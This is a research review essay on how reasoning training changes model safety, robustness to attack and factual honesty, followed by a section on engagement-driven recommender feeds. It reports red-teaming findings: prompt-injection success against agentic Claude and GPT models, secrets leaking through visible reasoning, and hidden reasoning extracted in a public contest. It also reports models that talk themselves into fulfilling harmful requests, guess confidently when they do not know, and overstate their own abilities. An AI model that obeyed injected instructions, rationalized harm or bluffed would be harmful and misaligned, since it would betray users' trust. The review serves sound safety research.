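Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, came closer to the comparison missing from OpenAI's results. They measured how harmful open models were before and after reasoning training that had no safety objective. All were Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Six were trained with verifiable rewards, five on mathematics and one on programming, and two others were trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning.

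Cho and colleagues gave each model 1,418 prompts from five collections, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other harms. Most of these test whether a model refuses a harmful request, not whether it resists a clever attack. One automatic judge scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another classified each one as harmful or not.

| Training | Change in harm score | 95% interval | Change in share of harmful answers |
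|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards | −0.02 | −0.04 to +0.01 | −3 percentage points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.83 | +0.78 to +0.87 | +25 percentage points |

The interval for verifiable rewards rules out an average increase close to the one from supervised fine-tuning, but results varied widely between models. When the published results are weighted by the number of prompts, the share of harmful answers rose by about 0.6 to 4 percentage points in four of the six models and fell by about 9 and 20 points in the two built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That starting model had given harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts, so it had few guardrails to lose. Cho and colleagues' claim that verifiable rewards "maintain" safety fairly describes the average, but the models that began with better guardrails mostly became slightly less safe.

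The 32-billion-parameter models allow the cleanest comparison between the two kinds of training because they share a starting model. The table below uses the largest collection (1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset) and problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| 32-billion-parameter model | Harmful answers | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 13.3% |
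| After verifiable rewards | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| OpenThinker (fine-tuned) | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| s1.1 (fine-tuned) | 50.3% | 53.3% |

Training with verifiable rewards did far less damage than fine-tuning, but it also barely improved this model, whose gain on the 30-problem exam amounts to one more problem solved. The fine-tuned models became much better at mathematics and much more harmful. The difference in safety may therefore reflect how much each model changed as well as the training method. Some of Cho and colleagues' smaller models did gain a lot from verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-7B went from solving almost no AIME problems to solving 15.6%, while its share of harmful answers rose by less than 3 points. This result is better evidence that the method itself does relatively little damage.

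### The theory behind the result

Cho and colleagues also prove a result about when safety should stay the same. They treat a model as choosing one of many possible paths to an answer. Each path has a probability $g$ of giving a correct answer and a probability $s$ of giving a safe one. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, it multiplies the weight of each path by $w = e^{g/\beta}$, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. The average change in safety is

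$$\Delta s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths.

Suppose a model uses two paths equally often, and training makes the more successful one three times as likely as the other. If both paths are safe 90% of the time, safety stays at 90%. If the successful path is safe 85% of the time and the other is safe 95% of the time, safety falls from 90% to 87.5%. Shapira and colleagues' proof about sycophancy has the same structure.

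The result that safety does not change at all assumes that training changes only how often the model takes each path, not how safe or successful each path is. It also assumes that success and safety are statistically independent across paths. Independence is believable for an arithmetic problem, where almost every answer is safe, but less so for a request where the most complete answer is also the most dangerous.

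The proof also treats each prompt separately, so it assumes that training on mathematics doesn't affect how the model responds to a request for malware. A real model uses the same parameters for both, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports this kind of transfer. After harmless reasoning training, models became more compliant in general and fulfilled harmful requests after playing down the harm in their reasoning, even when no attacker tried to trick them. A small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely fixed the problem and preserved their reasoning ability, which again suggests that the protection came from including safety in the objective.

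Cho and colleagues' models also did not come close to the optimum that the theorem describes. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model. At the optimum for that value, a path that succeeds one percentage point more often than another gains about 22,000 times as much weight. A model there would behave very differently from its starting point, but this one solved only one more exam problem than its starting point did. The measurements are therefore more informative than the theorem about what happens in practice.

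### When an attacker can see the reasoning

Extra thinking time also helps models that never had OpenAI's safety training. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced each model to stop or continue reasoning at set lengths, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. The prompts in both tests stated the rule to follow. Extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, where the prompts stated no rule. The difference Zaremba and colleagues found between clear and unclear rules therefore also appears in models from other developers.

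These results are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for harmful or secret content, longer reasoning lowered scores on every test. On the test with planted instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, scores fell by 20% to 40%.

A simple calculation explains why. If every token carries at least a small risk $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such token in $L$ tokens is at least

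$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

Wu and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions that appear there may be usable even if the model refuses in its final answer. But someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final result, and a model that repeats the instruction in its reasoning before rejecting it has done no harm. So the steepest decline, which was on planted instructions, is the least worrying in practice.

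Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy. Some models can call outside software while they reason, and an unsafe call does damage even if no one reads the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tool access, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Wu and colleagues also cite a public contest in which people extracted the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

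### When an attacker knows more about the model

Thinking also helps less when attackers can tailor an input to the internal workings of the model or of similar models. Altered images are the main example. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a version of o1 with vision misclassified 46% of one set of such images at first and still misclassified 39% with the most thinking time OpenAI reported. But on the mathematics tasks, attack success had tended toward zero.

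McDonald and colleagues' explanation is that a model must understand an input before it can apply a rule to it. They predict that extra computation helps most when a model has already seen something like the attack in training. They tested this on three related vision models with no, light and heavy adversarial training. The attacker had full access to each model and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. The defence was a rule in the prompt, which the researchers repeated up to five times as a crude way of adding computation. Under the strongest attack, the average number of steps the model resisted rose from 25 to 63 with heavy adversarial training, but only from 6 to 7 with none.

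Asking the models to reason step by step gave a less decisive result. On 200 altered images, reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% in the most robust model and from 38% to 44.5% in the least robust. McDonald and colleagues count only the larger gain as statistically significant, but the gains differ by just 4.5 points, which is weak evidence on 200 images that one model benefited more. Their test of a model actually trained to reason is more persuasive. Thousands of tokens of extra reasoning produced significant gains only after they made the part of the model that processes images more robust.

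### Evidence from 2026

Manipulation can also be ordinary social pressure. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models multiple-choice questions and challenged every correct answer eight times, for example by expressing doubt or claiming that most people disagreed. Eight of the nine held to their answers significantly better than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, though the differences were modest (0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations).

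Claude 4.5 was the exception, averaging 86% under pressure compared with 91% for GPT-4o, even though it had the best accuracy before any challenge, at 95%. DeepSeek-R1 also averaged slightly less than GPT-4o, but it did better on the main measure, which penalizes early failures most. High initial accuracy evidently does not guarantee that a model will keep its correct answers when challenged. The reasoning models also differ from GPT-4o in size, data and safety training, so reasoning may not explain the other models' gains.

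For models that browse the web and operate software, the main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Extended thinking did not prevent these failures, although the two settings also differ in many other ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-5.6, which resisted direct attacks well but failed more often when attacks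 arrived through tools and outside content.

Later models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are large gains in a quality that is not rewarded when models are trained to answer mathematics problems correctly. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, links the growing difficulty of these attacks to laboratories' efforts to train their models against them. He still advises against using a model where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. If he is right about the cause, the recent gains came mainly from adding resistance to the training objective, and they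 are not evidence that training for reasoning also improves resistance.

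## Reasoning models: factual accuracy and willingness to say "I don't know"

A reasoning model's knowledge of facts about the world and its willingness to admit ignorance are separate qualities, and verifiable rewards usually score neither. When someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, it can give the right date, give a wrong one or say it doesn't know. A factual test therefore produces three rates that add up to 100%: accuracy, the error rate (which developers often call the hallucination rate) and the abstention rate. If the model abstains less, its accuracy and error rate can both rise.

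### OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the report released with those two reasoning models, compares them with the earlier o1 on two factual tests. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
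| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI published the rates of right and wrong answers. Both appear to be shares of all questions, although OpenAI describes accuracy as covering only attempted answers. If that were so, the two rates should add up to 100% for every model, but o1's don't. The remainder, found by subtraction, is presumably mostly abstentions.

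The PersonQA error rate doubled between o1 and o3, which attracted many headlines. In April 2025, Willison doubted that the increase deserved so many, and noted that PersonQA is an internal test and that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details about it. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones.

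The figures fit that description. Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o1 attempted about 63 and o3 about 92. With 29 more attempts, o3 got 12 more answers right and 17 more wrong. Of the questions they did not get right, o1 left about 70% unanswered and o3 about 20%. The change was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 attempted nine more questions per 100 and got two more right and seven more wrong. OpenAI did not isolate the cause and called for more research. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that more reinforcement learning made o3 more willing to answer.

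### Why guessing raises the score

Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and on the other 50 their best guesses are right 20% of the time. Model A answers only when it knows, so it gets 50 right and none wrong, and says "I don't know" 50 times. Model B always answers, so it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B has higher accuracy, although both models have the same knowledge.

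Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar pair of models to explain why false answers persist. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure ranks above one that admits uncertainty. Students bluff in written exams for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still penalize uncertainty, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

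A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost $c$ points and an abstention earn 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - c(1-p) = p(1+c) - c.$$

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a random guess at a birthday is worth making. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same amount a right answer earns, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. Model B's guesses are right 20% of the time, so guessing lowers its expected score once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point. With a penalty of 1 point, Model B scores 20 and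 Model A scores 50.

By the same arithmetic, o3 beats o1 on PersonQA only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one. Someone who will check the answer anyway might weigh errors that lightly, but a journalist writing about a living person probably wouldn't.

Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, by influencing which methods and versions developers choose. Verifiable rewards affect models directly, through training, and usually don't penalize wrong answers. Any attempt has some chance of earning the reward and an abstention has none, so training tends to make models abstain less. Training for helpfulness worked against harmlessness in Anthropic's early assistants in a similar way.

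The underlying gaps in a model's knowledge exist before reasoning training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should produce some errors even if its training text contains none. They show that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones, which is impossible to do reliably for facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can affect whether the model answers in such cases or abstains.

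Ordinary assistant models also guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

### How reasoning training changes knowledge and abstention

Researchers can test whether a model is more accurate or merely attempts more questions by comparing it with another model on only the questions both attempted. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with three pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model from the same family. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and it is right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.30.

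| Family | Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Ordinary | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| | Reasoning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Ordinary | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary (V3) | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| | Reasoning (R1) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

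The number of questions differed between families, so the counts are comparable only within a pair. In every pair, the reasoning model left far fewer questions unanswered, which Tu and colleagues call "attempt inflation". Accuracy on the shared questions fell slightly in the smaller Qwen pair, hardly changed in the larger one and rose by 7 points in the DeepSeek pair. DeepSeek-R1 was also much better calibrated than V3, although still badly overconfident.

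Models can become less willing to abstain even without reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues also tested Qwen models trained only by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which left just 102 and 76 questions unanswered. But the examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the fine-tuned models may have copied its tendency to always answer.

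On this evidence, factual knowledge mostly survived reasoning training and sometimes improved, while willingness to abstain fell sharply. DeepSeek's gain in shared accuracy is the best candidate here for a beneficial side effect, but the cause is uncertain because V3 and R1 differ in more than one training stage. Tu and colleagues still consider verifiable rewards effective, but they want developers to report abstention and calibration alongside accuracy, since a score may rise partly because the model attempts more questions.

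Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect on abstention more directly by comparing the same models before and after training. They trained four open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on competition mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, then tested whether the models would decline questions that have no answer.

To make such questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems by deleting or blurring key information, adding impossible conditions, referring to missing objects or removing the question itself. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The solver must use the average of the rest to work out which one. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so it has no unique solution. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18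 numbers and confidently answered 37, even though the prompt had told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

Standard training reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, the three larger models refused to answer at most 9% of the questions in each of three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual. The factual set includes questions such as where all aliens are located.

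Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. After this training, the three larger models refused between 70% and 99% of unanswerable questions. The best result, 99%, was on the factual set, although all the added training problems were mathematical. The smallest model improved much less, from 0% to 4% on one of the mathematical sets and from 16% to 35% on the factual one.

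The remedy somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary problems. On four of the five answerable tests, the larger models' scores changed by between −5 and +2 percentage points. On the fifth, a set of 40 competition problems, they fell by 3 to 8 points. The smallest model lost 10 points there and gained little ability to refuse. Shi and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is fair for most of these tests but understates the drop on the last.

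The quality of the altered problems also limits the result. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's alterations correct, so some of the supposedly unanswerable training problems probably had answers. The researchers did verify the 246 altered problems they used for testing.

The new reward teaches a narrower skill than admitting ignorance. If a model thinks there is a probability $u$ that a problem is unanswerable, and would solve a sound version with probability $a$, answering earns $(1-u)a$ on average and refusing earns $u$. Refusing is better when

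$$u > \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

A model that solves half of all sound problems should therefore refuse once it estimates the chance of a flaw at more than one third. If it estimates that chance at zero, it should guess even when it is very unlikely to solve the problem. The high refusal rate on factual questions suggests that the models learned a broader rule than this. But the answerable tests were mostly mathematical, so they leave open whether the models also started refusing factual questions they could answer.

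### GPT-5, Claude and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models, including gpt-5-thinking, which it lists as the successor to o3, and gpt-5-main, which it lists as the successor to GPT-4o. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, and that 44% fewer of GPT-5's responses contained a major factual error. Since the comparison is with GPT-4o, it probably concerns gpt-5-main and shows little about reasoning training.

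Results on SimpleQA were less impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an August version of GPT-5 got 46% of questions right and 49% wrong, while an October version got 44% right and 52% wrong. Both left about 5% unanswered. These versions may not be the thinking model, but their results were close to o3's and no better than o1's.

The small thinking model improved much more. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* gives the model's SimpleQA error rate as about 26%, compared with about 75% for o4-mini. More knowledge can't explain most of this improvement. o4-mini attempted nearly every question and got about a fifth right, so if all the eliminated errors had become correct answers, accuracy would have risen to around 70%, far above o3's. The Decoder reports that OpenAI designed the newer model to admit uncertainty much more often. Most of the eliminated errors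 therefore probably became abstentions, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

OpenAI later put more weight on everyday use. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another model, with access to the web, look for factual errors in the answers. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports these results for three successive thinking models:

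| Thinking model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Progress was uneven, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. These rates are much lower than those on SimpleQA, but they are per claim or per conversational response, and people ask ChatGPT many easy questions. The rates also don't show how often the models abstained.

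*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's 2026 test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a hard question set correctly, compared with 41% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. It therefore abstained on about a third of the questions it did not get right. That share is larger than o3's on PersonQA and smaller than o1's, but the questions differ too much to rank the models.

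OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on harder material, ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. The test measures how often a response contains any error and how often the new model repeats the one the user reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors.

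The choice of conversations may favour new models. If some of the reported errors came from the baseline model, the test includes cases selected because that model had failed, and even an equally accurate successor would look better on them. Shorter answers can also contain fewer errors because they contain fewer claims. On a separate test of health questions, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, whereas Astra's were almost the same length, so brevity is less likely to explain Astra's gain.

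The improvement was largest when the models reasoned very little, so longer thinking is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI also changed Astra's initial training data and the grading during reinforcement learning to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what OpenAI intends. These changes may have added some honesty to the objective.

Astra also became more open about what it cannot do. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that normally requires web search, without access to the search tool. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a separate test of false claims about a model's own abilities, where the rate was 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, noticing a missing tool is easier than noticing a missing fact, and neither test measures how often Astra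 says "I don't know" to a factual question it would otherwise get wrong.

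## Recommender systems: when engagement tracks reported satisfaction

Social media and video platforms optimize engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. This record does not include users' opinions of the time they spent, so a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the items in a feed, can raise engagement without making anyone more satisfied.

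### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show, a recommender predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply and so on. It multiplies each predicted probability $p_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n.$$

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains that each interaction's weight reflects how strongly the designers think it signals value.

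Changing the weights on predicted likes and replies can reverse the ranking of two posts. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, both chances are 3%. If likes and replies count equally, the photo scores higher, at 0.105 to 0.06. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the political post scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.235. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) cite 27 as the upper end of the extra weight that X, formerly Twitter, gave to predicted replies.

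Platforms also optimize at other levels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms. It describes how platforms run experiments for one or two weeks to decide whether to launch a change, make comparisons over 6 to 12 months with users who did not get the new features, and set company-wide goals such as the number of daily users. A change that does well in the short experiment can do badly in the longer comparison.

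### How platforms ask about satisfaction

Some surveys ask about one post, for example whether it was worth the user's time. Others ask about the whole visit or the platform in general. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation.

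Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. Where predicted survey answers are part of the ranking formula, the objective partly includes satisfaction, as InstructGPT's objective partly included truthfulness.

Survey answers also depend on the question and the response scale. On five-point scales, people seldom choose anything but 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran up to "absolutely outstanding". A survey about enjoyment can favour different recommendations from a survey about time well spent. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt that their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service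 again.

### Return visits and deeper signals

The best evidence for engagement ranking comes from user retention. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less. When Facebook and Instagram ran such tests in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in a similar group at Twitter saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used measures of content quality, so engagement predictions may not account for the whole difference.

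Retention is still a measure of behaviour, and direct measures of satisfaction moved much less. In 2018 Facebook compared users who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with users who did not. The number reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking. Differences on other questions, such as whether the feed was relevant, were barely significant or not significant. Facebook's samples were large (one survey in this period had 100,000 respondents), so a big average effect would probably have shown up. But Cunningham and colleagues say most ranking changes affect satisfaction too little for experiments to detect reliably.

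Platforms' experience suggests that some kinds of engagement are better guides than others. Workshop participants thought that long, effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, were more valuable than quick ones for keeping users coming back over the long term. There is little public evidence, but in one well-known case, YouTube switched in 2012 from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but return visits rose in the long run.

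Two other experiments show how misleading the first few weeks can be:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook removed many quality measures from some users' feeds, and the largest effect came from no longer demoting clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

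In both cases, better content and long-term engagement went together. Optimizing for return visits may therefore plausibly improve content quality too. But the platforms had added the quality measures by hand, so the experiments do not show that a system optimizing for return visits would have improved content without them.

Waiting two years for every result is impractical, so researchers look for surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. A surrogate is perfect only if all of a change's long-term effect passes through it. Clicks fail this test when a misleading headline gets a click today but annoys the reader enough to leave next month. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), based on experiments at Netflix, predicts a long-term outcome from earlier readings of the same outcome. It concludes that, under fairly reasonable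 assumptions, running more and shorter tests is worth the loss of reliability. The method in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats early behaviour as an imperfect indicator of the later outcome.

These methods can make early engagement a better guide to later engagement, but they don't establish that either tracks satisfaction. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on another industry workshop, finds "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for predicting behaviour. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement.

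Adding survey answers to the ranking formula has had some success. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It later used clicks on the "X" that dismisses a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3% while inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term return, though there is no clear public evidence of this. These changes work by making the objective less partial, as does adding unanswerable problems to a reasoning model's training.

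### What Twitter's ranking amplified

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

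| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

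Milli and colleagues had preregistered these comparisons, and all the differences remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking satisfied users' stated preferences only slightly better overall and did worse on political tweets, so it presumably did better on other tweets.

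Reported satisfaction rose slightly overall but fell for political tweets. The overall gain contradicts the strong form of the degradation thesis, at least for this measure of satisfaction.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. What people say they want is evidently a partial objective too. The experiment could not show whether people would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half of them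 had been picked for engagement.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, and the study covered only one point in time. Rating tweets one by one may also miss part of what people want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults also distinguished engaging posts from those an ideal feed would prioritize, but they judged feeds as a whole, including the balance of perspectives.

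### Stated values on X

Epstein and colleagues studied the same platform, by then called X, in September and October 2024. They recruited 715 US users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed. The researchers measured which of those posts the main "For You" feed was more likely to show.

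People followed accounts that broadly matched their values. The average rank correlation between a person's own values and those in the followed accounts' posts was 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. The average correlation between a person's own values and those the feed amplified was −0.15 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.13). Both correlations are modest, but even when selecting from accounts people had chosen to follow, the feed tended to amplify the values they said they cared about less.

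| Correlation with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the figure for amplification was again about −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04.

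Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to argue. If the ranking formula gives replies a large weight, users who argue with a post will see more posts like it. This explanation fits the data, but the study did not test it causally. The evidence on replies is also limited, because the analysis of personal engagement used 961 actions by 149 people and only 6.8% of those actions were replies, which would be about 65.

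People's values are also a less direct measure of their satisfaction than the question Milli and colleagues asked, since someone who cares deeply about tradition may not want to read about it every morning. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values that their feeds should promote, and the ranking based on those values was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. This suggests that ranking by engagement neither promotes nor suppresses content that matches people's values.

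X has apparently changed its formula since. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. He said that X had recently made predicted replies to friends' posts count 15 times as much, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, much of the ragebait came from how X weighted predicted replies, and a different engagement formula could remove it.

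### A model of impulses and considered preferences

A user can reply to a post or watch another video without being glad of it later. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who thinks the guest wants more will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone moves it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. Kleinberg et al. model a well-intentioned platform and examine when engagement will still mislead it.

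A user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth $v$ on average to the user's considered self, for as long as that self remains interested, and costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, interest continues with probability $q$. But each item also has a probability $p$ of setting off an impulse to see one more, even if interest has ended. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ moreishness. The expected number of items in a session is

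$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the first term counts the items the user wanted and the second counts the unwanted ones that follow. The expected net benefit to the considered self is

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The considered self decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if $S$ is not negative. A platform can observe $T$ but not $S$.

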